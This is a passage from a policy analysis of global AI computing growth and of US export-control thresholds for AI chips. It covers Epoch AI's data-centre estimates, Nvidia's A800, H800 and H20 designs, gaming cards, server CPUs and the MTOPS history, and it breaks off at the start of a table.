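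Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The largest site has grown at the same rate, but the match depends partly on the dates compared. According to Epoch AI, the new computing power that customers receive each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia's H100 reached the market, but has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

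The stock eventually grows at the same rate as these additions. If additions grow in proportion to e^(*kt*), the stock is their integral, e^(*kt*) ÷ *k* plus a constant, and the constant matters less every year. A stock that grew quickly in 2023 should therefore slow towards 2.5 times a year. Growth has since slowed almost to that rate. Epoch AI found a 2.6-fold rise in total 8-bit computing power for the most recent year.

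The older part of the 3.3-fold trend is also based on less data. Epoch AI's sales estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Adding companies partway through a series makes growth look faster unless someone corrects for it. But the missing early sales have little effect on the current total. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the last two years account for 84% of it.

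Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant sign of it. Quarterly sales could also have dipped because customers were between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Meanwhile, Epoch AI reported in November that Google's supplier Broadcom had doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

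How quickly a threshold goes out of date depends on what it limits. A cap on the computing power of one data centre goes out of date as the largest sites grow, which they do by a factor of 3.3 a year. A national quota, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, goes out of date as the world's total AI computing power grows, now by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

### From cooling fans to chip counts

Few owners publish how many chips a data centre holds, so researchers infer it. Cooling equipment is the most useful clue. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains that AI chips produce so much heat that the chillers and fans stand outside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove. From this it estimates the IT power, which it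 checks against building permits and company statements. To estimate computing power, it then multiplies the IT power by the energy efficiency of the chips the owner most likely uses.

Colossus 2 is one of the best-documented sites. In September 2025 a satellite image showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing later described a first cluster of about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts, a second of 110,000 chips, and an expansion with at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches these steps to images from October, April and June. The estimates of IT power for June are 946 megawatts from the chip counts, about 850 from the cooling equipment and about 900 from the gas turbines, all within about 11% of each other.

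Most data centres have no filing that states their computing power. For Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI has to work it out from the cooling, other regulatory filings and the chips that Google had available at the time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents now and 904,000 in 2028, with IT power rising from 237 to 395 megawatts. Computing power would rise 4.5-fold and electrical power only 1.7-fold, so most of the gain would come from newer chips, which satellite images can't show. If Google installs those chips a year late, the 2028 estimate will be far too high, even if Epoch AI has counted the cooling fans correctly.

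Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. For the computing power of record holders, the factor is 1.3. Five of the eight increases from one record to the next in the June fit are smaller than a factor of 1.3, including Meta's lead over Amazon in February 2026 (490,000 to 470,000). The order of the record holders is uncertain as a result, and other analysts disagree with Epoch AI about it. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI lists New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

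Outsiders can repeat only part of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method for calculating energy use but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

Errors in the estimates for individual sites affect the growth rate less, but the trend is still fitted to only nine or ten points. Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations in which it randomly changed the size and date of each site, picked out the record holders again and refitted the trend. The middle 90% of results showed growth of 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. The nine-month doubling time found by Pilz and colleagues lies inside that range, so these data can't show whether the largest sites now grow faster than before.

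The data also cover only part of the world's AI computing power. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their clusters held 10 to 20% of it, with Google's chips especially under-represented. Epoch AI's newer database covered about 15% when it opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, 26% in March 2026, and 44% in September, with 86 sites. Adding up the listed sites would give too low a world total, so Epoch estimates the total from chip sales instead. Missing sites matter less for the record series, which uses only the largest site at each date. Epoch thinks it has probably missed at least one record holder, and that a missing site could be outside the United States.

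### Power, money and the years to 2030

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030, when the leading cluster would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but expected power to be the main obstacle.

Construction plans through 2028 support that view. The largest planned site by power is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Growing from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts to that level in a year and a half means doubling every 16 months. If the record doubled every ten months instead, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by then. Companies can still announce larger projects, since the fastest builders go from empty land to a working data centre in under two years. But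 Epoch AI reviewed the known candidates in June and concluded that the computing record is unlikely to grow faster than its current trend through 2028.

The growth of computing power should slow less than the growth of electrical power. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Colossus 1 had 100,000 in September 2024, so computing power would have almost tripled each year in between. Hyperion would have about 3.3 times the computing power of Colossus 2 today with 1.7 times the electrical power, so the rest of the increase has to come from more efficient chips.

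Power supply is already holding some projects back. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports on an International Energy Agency study that describes power production and distribution as barely keeping up. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects are late. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, such a site would hold about 24,000 to 35,000 H100-equivalents. Enough small sites would keep the world's total computing power growing even if the largest site stopped growing. Pilz and colleagues expected companies to train models across several sites if no single site could get enough power, and Epoch AI notes that developers have already done so on a smaller scale.

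Some companies avoid the grid by building their own power plants. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get permission sooner. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants that would serve data centres directly. In January, Epoch AI compared the capacity of all the world's AI data centres with New York State's peak demand, about 31 gigawatts. The planned gas plants would have almost six times that capacity. Developers won't build everything they plan, but a small fraction of the 177 gigawatts could power several sites of the size Pilz and colleagues projected.

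Money looks like a weaker limit for now, although costs have risen faster than the 2025 projection. Colossus had $7 billion of hardware in March 2025. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion and expects it to reach $58 billion in early 2027. If costs then grew 1.9 times a year, the record cost would pass $200 billion in early 2029, more than a year ahead of the projection. In June, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at the same pace. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, and its spending has been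 growing fourfold a year.

The International Energy Agency's forecast implies the sharpest slowdown. If the power that AI data centres need doubles over four years and computing per watt keeps improving 1.34 times a year, the world's AI computing power would grow about 1.6 times a year, no faster than the computing power of a single chip grows now. Tenfold growth would then take almost five years, compared with two years and five months at the present rate of 2.6 times a year. The largest data centre's computing power grows 3.3 times a year, so it takes less than two years to grow tenfold.

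## Which chips a fixed threshold misses and which it catches

BIS has twice changed its tests for AI chips because Nvidia had designed products for China that fell just outside them. These products escaped mainly because the tests omitted an important feature, which Nvidia then provided as much of as it could, rather than because chips had become faster. Growth in computing power mostly causes the opposite error, pushing gaming cards and server processors over thresholds that BIS wrote for AI chips.

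| Date | Event | Time since BIS's last change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS controls chips with both a TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 gigabytes per second | |
| November 2022 | Nvidia offers the A800 | 1 month |
| March 2023 | Nvidia offers the H800 | 5 months |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS drops the link test and adds performance density | 12 months |
| 9 November 2023 | Nvidia already has samples of the H20 | 3 weeks |
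| 9 April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20 | 18 months |

Nvidia could respond within weeks because it only had to switch off parts of chips it already made. BIS took 11 months to act against the A800 and 17 against the H20. For about 28 of the 30 months between the first rule and the last change, Nvidia had at least samples of a chip designed to fall outside the rule in force.

### Slower links: the A800 and H800

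The October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 (300 trillion 16-bit operations per second) and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. BIS assumed that AI capability depends on how fast chips compute and on connecting many of them, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS.

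The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia avoided them by slowing the links. The A800 kept the A100's TPP of 4,992, and the H800 kept the H100's 15,832. CSIS puts the A800's link speed at 400 gigabytes per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips as basically identical to the originals apart from the links and, on the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which AI does not need.

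Slower links make training harder because chips that share a training run have to exchange results constantly, but customers can partly compensate in software. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with a few thousand H800s by reorganising the work among them.

Another weakness, according to CSIS, is that a manufacturer could understate a chip's link speed or sell a chip whose speed the customer could raise later. The 2022 rule covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes per second, but it relied on the speed stated in the manufacturer's own manual or brochure.

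The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so it set no limit on the TPP of a chip with slow links. When Nvidia followed the A800 with the H800, the TPP of the best exportable chip rose 3.2-fold in four months. If BIS had kept the rule, Nvidia could have made a slow-linked version of every later chip, and China's best imports would have matched the best available chip in TPP indefinitely. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 2022 rule would have left a 3.54-fold gap by 2025, but they count only chips that Nvidia actually made, and Nvidia had no reason to make more slow-linked versions after the rule changed.

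In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips its rule did not cover could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It dropped the link test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule, and added the performance density test.

### Fast memory: the H20

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip made from a single die can have a TPP of up to just under 2,400 without a licence, as long as its density is below 3.2. At 2,400 or more, it avoids the licence requirement only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 2,400 ÷ 1.6 = 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. The H100's die, one of the largest in production, has an area of 814 square millimetres.

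Nvidia designed the H20 almost exactly to these limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400. It uses the H100's die with much of its arithmetic hardware switched off, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that Nvidia had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, before the new rule took effect, and that mass production was due to start within a month.

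The density test did prevent one workaround, because joining two dies of this size would have raised the limit only to about 2,600. But the test is flawed because it counts the whole area of the die, including any part the manufacturer has switched off. BIS meant density to separate newer, more efficient designs from older ones, but a modern chip with most of its arithmetic disabled gets the same density as an old one.

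The H20 kept the modern parts that BIS did not measure, including its memory. Tom's Hardware lists the H20's memory bandwidth as 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, and its memory size as 96 gigabytes, compared with 80. The 2022 rule explicitly excluded traffic to and from a chip's working memory from its measure of link speed, and the 2023 rule did not add a limit on that traffic.

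Fast memory matters most for inference, which means running a finished model. A language model produces its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second for one user. The H100 can produce at most 48.

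Arithmetic speed hardly matters in this case. Each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so 57 tokens a second require 8 trillion operations per second, less than 3% of the 296 trillion the H20 can perform at 8 bits.

The H20 loses its advantage when serving many users at once, because a chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. At 37 simultaneous requests, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed, and its total output stays at about 2,100 tokens a second however many users are added. The H100 overtakes it at 44 requests and keeps gaining until nearly 300, when it produces almost seven times as much. This calculation leaves out the record of each conversation, which the chip must also read from memory and can't share between users, so in practice the H20 keeps its advantage beyond 44 requests.

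According to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, the H20 generates 20% more tokens per second than the H100 when it handles few requests at once, almost exactly its lead in memory bandwidth. In Tom's Hardware's comparison, the H20 is up to 6.69 times slower for training, which mostly needs arithmetic. ITIF, a think tank that favours looser controls, calls the two chips comparable in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, but they are comparable only in memory.

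Whether the H20 showed a failure of the 2023 rule depends on what BIS wanted to prevent. BIS wrote that it revised the limits to control chips used for AI training, and the H20 is a poor training chip. But BIS also worried about China's use of finished models, and ChinaTalk argues that inference, the running of finished models, has since become more important.

### The April 2025 notices

In December 2024, before it restricted the H20, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacks beside the processor in most AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so Chinese data centres could still buy H20s containing the memory that Chinese chipmakers could no longer buy separately.

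On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, according to a company statement in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that it also affected AMD's MI308.

Nvidia's statement describes the limits without giving numbers. The numbers come from Intel, which told Chinese customers about them in a message that the Financial Times reported and investingLive summarised:

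- 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth;
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input and output;
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for both together.

A chip needs a licence if it reaches the limit for memory bandwidth, the limit for input/output bandwidth, or the limit for the two combined. The combined limit stops designers from trading one kind of bandwidth for the other. A chip with 1,300 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 900 of input/output bandwidth is under both separate limits but well over the combined one.

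Intel's numbers are probably right, because Tom's Hardware reported that the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill in Congress, used the same three. But they don't quite match Nvidia's description. The H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times Intel's figure of 1,400 gigabytes per second, so a chip with 2,000 would need a licence by Intel's account but perhaps not by Nvidia's. BIS sent the limits directly to companies and did not add them to 3A090, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which account is right.

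The notices left Nvidia with a $5.5 billion charge. ITIF objects that the government penalised companies for designing products that complied with its rules. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary until January 2025, had warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold to enable AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The controls on the H20 came 16 months after her warning, under the next administration. The government later approved sales of the H20 and then of the H200, which the Council on Foreign Relations says has over six times the H20's processing power.

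### Would the chips have escaped without progress?

The A800, H800 and H20 escaped the thresholds because of what BIS chose to measure, not because technology advanced. Nvidia could have made all three even if technical progress had stopped on the day BIS published each rule. It could have made the A800 and H800 because the A100 and H100 already existed in October 2022, and it could have made the H20 from the H100's die and slightly faster memory.

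Updating the TPP threshold more often would therefore not have solved the problem. If BIS had lowered the limit from 2,400 to 2,000, Nvidia could have disabled a few more of the H20's arithmetic units and kept its fast memory. The chip would have been just as fast for a user who sends it one request at a time.

Such an escape becomes more valuable every year as chips improve. A limit on one part of a chip doesn't stop the other parts from improving, and a designer can reuse those improvements from the company's newest products at little extra cost. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip has 19,200 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. With that memory and the H20's TPP, a new chip for China could generate 274 tokens per second for one user in the example above, nearly five times as many as the H20. It would comply with the 2023 rule, which doesn't limit memory bandwidth, but not with the 2025 notices.

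The TPP limit would still cap total output for many users at about 2,100 tokens a second, because arithmetic speed sets that maximum. A company could use the new memory to offer faster answers, but it would need as many chips as before to serve a large number of people.

The 2025 notices close off much of this growth, but their memory-bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second is strict. The A100 of 2020 already moves about 2,000, so the limit covers practically every leading data-centre chip since then, whatever its TPP. Designers can still improve memory size, energy use and price, which BIS does not limit. The gap in TPP is already much smaller per dollar than per chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300 has 23.6 times the H20's TPP but only 5.16 times its TPP per dollar.

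### The RTX 4090

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card went on sale in October 2022, days after BIS published its first rule. It can perform 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense data, for a TPP of 330.3 × 16 = 5,285, which is higher than the A100's. The first rule did not cover it because its links to other chips are far slower than 600 gigabytes per second, as gaming cards don't need fast links. When BIS dropped the link-speed test a year later to stop exports of the A800 and H800, slow links no longer kept gaming cards outside the rule.

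BIS expected this problem, so it made an exception for chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Without it, many cards weaker than the RTX 4090 would have fallen under the strictest controls. Nvidia's RTX 4080, for example, has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8, above the limits of 1,600 and 5.92. BIS wrote that it wanted to avoid controlling more and more such chips in future.

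A gaming card above 4,800 still qualifies for the Notified Advanced Computing exception. The seller needs a written purchase order and has to notify BIS only once, before the first shipment to China under that order. CSET notes that the standard BIS uses to review these notices is unknown. Notice is required only for shipments to Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In CSET's example, a Vietnamese subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu could buy an RTX 4090 without the seller notifying BIS.

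Nvidia also made a card for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700. It was about 11% slower than the original, and Chinese customers could buy it without any notice to BIS. That difference in speed seems to have done little for US security.

To decide whether a chip is for data centres, BIS looks at its features, such as a fast connection socket, and at how the company advertises it. Chips based on the same die can therefore face different thresholds. Nvidia's L20, a data-centre card for China, uses a cut-down version of the die in the RTX 4090. The L20 has to stay below the lower thresholds, but these don't apply to a gaming card with that die up to a TPP of 4,800. As a result, a Chinese buyer could get twice the H20's TPP in an RTX 4090D. But the gaming card has much less memory, and its slow links to other chips make it a poor choice for models that need many chips.

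### Server processors

The exceptions for gaming cards don't cover data-centre central processing units (CPUs), which run a computer's ordinary programs. In an AI server, one CPU often directs four or more AI chips. CSET analysed more than 900 chips and found that some CPUs had already reached the thresholds. Four may need a full licence for China: three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1, which was designed for AI training. Another 13, all Intel Xeon server processors, appear to qualify for the lighter notice.

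BIS probably did not intend 3A090 to cover CPUs. Its listed examples include graphics processors and several kinds of AI chip, but no CPUs, while a separate control in the same 2022 rule names CPUs and sets a much lower threshold. CSET infers that BIS either meant to leave CPUs out of the AI chip controls or did not expect them to become fast enough to be covered for years. But the 3A090 list is only illustrative, so a CPU that meets its thresholds is covered.

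CPUs are approaching the threshold because designers have added circuits that multiply matrices. Running a model on the CPU alone avoids the delay of moving data to and from a separate AI chip, and the program is easier to write than one that divides the work between them. CSET reports that Alibaba Cloud advertises Intel's fifth-generation Xeon CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and that Naver, a South Korean company, is replacing Nvidia chips with Xeons for some applications.

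Manufacturers rarely publish the figure that BIS needs for a CPU's TPP. CSET calculates it by multiplying the number of cores, the operations each core can perform per tick of the clock, and the clock speed. Take a processor with 64 cores, each capable of 2,048 8-bit operations per tick, which is close to Intel's largest fifth-generation Xeon. At 2.9 gigahertz, the highest speed all its cores can reach together, it performs

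64 × 2,048 × 2.9 billion = 380 trillion operations per second,

so its TPP is 380 × 8, or about 3,040. At its base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, the TPP is only about 1,990.

Whether the rule applies depends on the clock speed used. The processor has roughly 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 2.0 at the higher speed, which puts it in the lower band of 3A090, and 1.3 at the lower speed, which leaves it uncontrolled. CSET uses the higher speed because BIS asks for the theoretical maximum, but it wants BIS to say explicitly which speed counts.

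### When ordinary products cross 4,800

The ageing formula can estimate when more gaming cards and server processors will reach a TPP of 4,800, but the estimate depends heavily on the doubling time. The doubling time is 1.43 years for Nvidia's data-centre chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a study by Baily and others, which found that the speeds of graphics processors of every kind, including those in laptops, rose 23% a year, or doubled every ln 2 ÷ ln 1.23 = 3.35 years. That study left out Tensor Cores, so TPP may have grown faster.

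| Product | TPP at the start | Crosses 4,800 if TPP doubles every 1.43 years | Every 3.35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card half as fast as an RTX 4090, October 2022 | 2,640 | start of 2024 | autumn 2025 |
| Card a quarter as fast, October 2022 | 1,320 | mid-2025 | start of 2029 |
| Card an eighth as fast, October 2022 | 660 | late 2026 | 2032 |
| 64-core server processor, end of 2023 | 3,040 | late 2024 | early 2026 |

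Even the slower rate may overstate how quickly gaming cards improve. Nvidia's next top card, the RTX 5090 of January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, which is 27% more than the RTX 4090 had 27 months earlier. At that pace, TPP doubles in almost seven years, and the successors to a card a quarter as fast as the RTX 4090 would not reach the 4,800 threshold until about 2035. Two cards are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the threshold will affect only the most expensive gaming cards for some time.

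Server processors have improved faster. In 2024 Intel doubled the number of cores in its largest Xeon to 128, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 6,000 by CSET's method. CSET expects a growing share of CPUs to exceed the thresholds as manufacturing improves and customers demand more AI performance.

The exception for chips outside data centres raises the limit from 1,600 to 4,800, which allows log₂ 3 = 1.58 extra doublings. This delays the problem by a little over two years at the data-centre rate and by more than five at the rate for all graphics processors.

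### Are exceptions enough?

Companies have complained since 2022 that the controls reach too far into ordinary trade. In comments on the first rule, one wrote that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it restricted sales of consumer technology worldwide. Another objected that a civilian computer could need a licence because it contained a single controlled chip. BIS kept that part of the rule, arguing that buyers could otherwise get controlled chips by ordering products that contain them. But it said the computer controls do not cover routers, network switches or DNA sequencing machines.

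The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) made a similar complaint about the GAIN AI Act, calling it an unprecedented expansion of export controls that companies could not comply with in practice. The bill would have required BIS to refuse licences for advanced chips, and for any product containing one, unless the seller could certify that it met certain conditions. Its text in the Congressional Record (2025) also said that US policy should be to deny licences for the most powerful AI chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The RTX 5090 exceeds that TPP, and its memory bandwidth of about 1,800 gigabytes per second exceeds the bill's limit of 1,400.

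BIS addresses these complaints well for gaming cards, with exceptions that leave most cards uncontrolled and require only a notice for the fastest ones. The exceptions do little to weaken the controls, because slow links make gaming cards less useful in large clusters. As long as the cards improve slowly, BIS could keep the exceptions working by occasionally raising the 4,800 limit.

Server processors are harder to exempt. CSET warns that if BIS removed them from the controls, China could use them to run AI models and free its scarce AI chips for developing new models. If BIS keeps them under the controls, manufacturers can make versions for China with the matrix circuits switched off. Intel similarly disabled a set of instructions on its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first in software and later permanently in the hardware.

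Such versions would suit BIS, since customers would lose the AI functions but keep an ordinary processor. But CSET fears that Chinese companies would expect further restrictions and switch to domestic suppliers such as Loongson and Huawei's HiSilicon. China provided 27% of Intel's revenue across all products in 2023, so even a partial switch could leave Intel with less money to develop new processors.

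Controls on CPUs would also be harder to enforce. BIS expects chip factories to investigate a customer's design if it has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, because that combination suggests a controlled AI chip. Few CPUs use such memory, so a Chinese company could order a powerful CPU without triggering the check. CSET recommends that BIS add a separate warning sign for CPUs if it keeps controlling them.

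## Raising the threshold by decision, from the 1990s to 2026

The United States controlled exports of fast computers long before AI chips existed, and for years it kept the thresholds up to date by raising them. Between 1992 and 2002, the main threshold rose almost a thousandfold. In 2022, the government deliberately stopped this practice and let the gap between American and exportable chips widen. In January 2026, it partly resumed the practice.

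### Thresholds in MTOPS

The old thresholds were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of a whole computer's calculated peak speed. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces them from 1992, when the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS.

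In January 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and other countries where officials saw a risk of weapons proliferation or of buyers passing computers on. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers could get computers of up to 2,000. The government dropped this distinction in 2000.

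| Announced | Threshold | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Any export |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Any export |
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
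| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) | Tier 3 |

From October 1995 to January 2002 the tier 3 threshold rose 27-fold, doubling every 1.3 years on average. That is about as fast as the best AI chips improve now. Starting from the 1992 threshold of 195 MTOPS gives a doubling every year, but this compares a threshold for all exports with one for tier 3 alone.

The average doesn't show how uneven the increases were. The government left the threshold at 7,000 for almost four years. If computers improved at the same rate, doubling in speed every 1.3 years, they became about seven times as fast in that period, and the threshold became about seven times as strict relative to the best machines. The government then raised the threshold five times in two and a half years.

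Without those increases, the controls would soon have covered ordinary office computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have exceeded the 1995 threshold. The last increase seems to have followed Intel's introduction of the Itanium processor, which ran at 6,500 MTOPS. A popular type of server with 32 of these processors reached 190,000 MTOPS, and the new threshold let companies sell it to tier 3 countries.

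### Between what can be controlled and what sensitive uses need

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, which Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation published as *Building on the Basics*. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the study found that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls because computers were improving quickly and spreading around the world. For the short term, it recommended setting upper and lower thresholds based on militarily important uses. It also recommended that the government accept that it could not control some technologies at all.

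This reasoning puts a threshold between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computers that the United States cannot keep from a buyer, because other countries sell them or because they are too common to track. A threshold below that speed costs American companies sales without denying the buyer anything. The upper bound is the lowest speed that a sensitive use requires, because a higher threshold would let the buyer get a computer fast enough for that use.

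The gap between the bounds shrinks because technical progress raises the lower bound every year, while the upper bound stays fixed unless the task changes or someone finds a more efficient way to do it. Suppose a weapons simulation needs 50,000 MTOPS and buyers can freely get 7,000. That leaves log₂(50,000 ÷ 7,000) = 2.8 doublings, or about 3.7 years if each doubling takes 1.3 years. After that, no threshold can keep buyers from running the simulation, and the government has to stop trying or find another kind of control.

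Even in 1995, the threshold could not be raised without allowing exports of computers powerful enough for some military work. Engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter plane, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, a seventh of what a civilian buyer in China could soon import without a licence.

Under the study's test, the government has grounds to raise a threshold when the lower bound overtakes it. But the government is also supposed to check which sensitive uses the higher threshold would allow, and it did that badly.

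### The auditors' objections

A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase with a report on how easily other countries could supply such computers, every potential military use of them, and what those uses would mean for US security. The law also created a lower threshold, above which exporters had to notify the government before a sale to tier 3. Increases in that threshold took effect only six months after the president's report. At a doubling time of 1.3 years, computers become about 30% faster in six months.

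The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, repeatedly found these reports inadequate. In *Export Controls* (December 2000), GAO objected that the two reports of that year considered only individual computers, although foreign buyers could already link computers into clusters faster than the new thresholds. The reports also discussed only selected military uses, although the law required them to cover all of them. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that GAO also criticized the government for basing its increases on which computers were available (the lower bound in the 1995 study) and not on an assessment of security. By their account, GAO also objected that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

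GAO also criticised the measure, arguing that MTOPS depended on a processor's clock rate and left out memory speed and the connections between processors. In 2001 a CSIS commission concluded that no single number could measure a modern computer system and that the government should abolish the controls. That January, President Clinton had also said he favoured ending them, but the 1997 law was still in force. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing it. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better than none.

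In 2006 the government changed how it measured computer performance for the controls, which stayed in place. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted adjusted peak performance (APP), which members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on in December 2005. The arrangement is a voluntary group of countries that coordinate controls on arms and on civilian technology with military uses. APP counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers.

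GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) examined the new threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops. Officials could not show how they had chosen 0.75 over the other values they considered. They had judged what computers were available abroad partly from the Top500 ranking, which is based on self-reported figures. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. Under the new threshold, 28 of them could go to countries such as China without a licence or conditions.

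The Defense Department replied that military uses were too numerous and changed too quickly for a complete list. It added that computers last three to six years, so many of the exported machines were obsolete or soon would be. GAO answered that a computer no longer useful to the US government may still be useful to another country's military. People have the same disagreement today about selling China chips that are a generation or two old.

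BIS also raised APP thresholds in 2011, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) record two more increases. Wassenaar members had agreed on both of these later increases the previous December, and BIS took about seven and nine months, respectively, to put them into US rules. Working through Wassenaar means foreign competitors face similar thresholds, but it takes longer.

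APP would have made a poor threshold for AI chips, because AI work mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's B300 has a lower APP than the B200 because its 64-bit arithmetic was reduced, even though its TPP is more than 50% higher.

### The end of the sliding scale

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the practice of raising thresholds as technology advanced. He said in a speech that the United States had followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, and that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced processor and memory chips. Three weeks later BIS published the first AI chip controls, with a TPP threshold of 4,800.

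Under a sliding scale, the ratio between the best available chip and the threshold stays about the same. If chip performance doubles every 1.43 years and a new generation arrives every two years, a two-generation lead over the threshold is always a sevenfold ratio. Under a fixed threshold, the ratio doubles every 1.43 years. It was 3.3 in October 2022, when Nvidia's H100 was the best chip. At the trend rate it would have reached 21 by July 2026, but it reached 34 with AMD's MI455X.

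This is a success by Sullivan's standard, so BIS did not simply forget to update the number. The policy may still not last, because the lower bound in the 1995 study rises whether or not the United States wants a larger lead.

### Did BIS keep its promise of yearly updates?

When BIS revised the chip controls in October 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that updates would probably follow at least once a year. The record since then looks like this:

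| Date | What BIS did | Performance thresholds for chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Introduced the AI chip controls | TPP of 4,800, with fast links |
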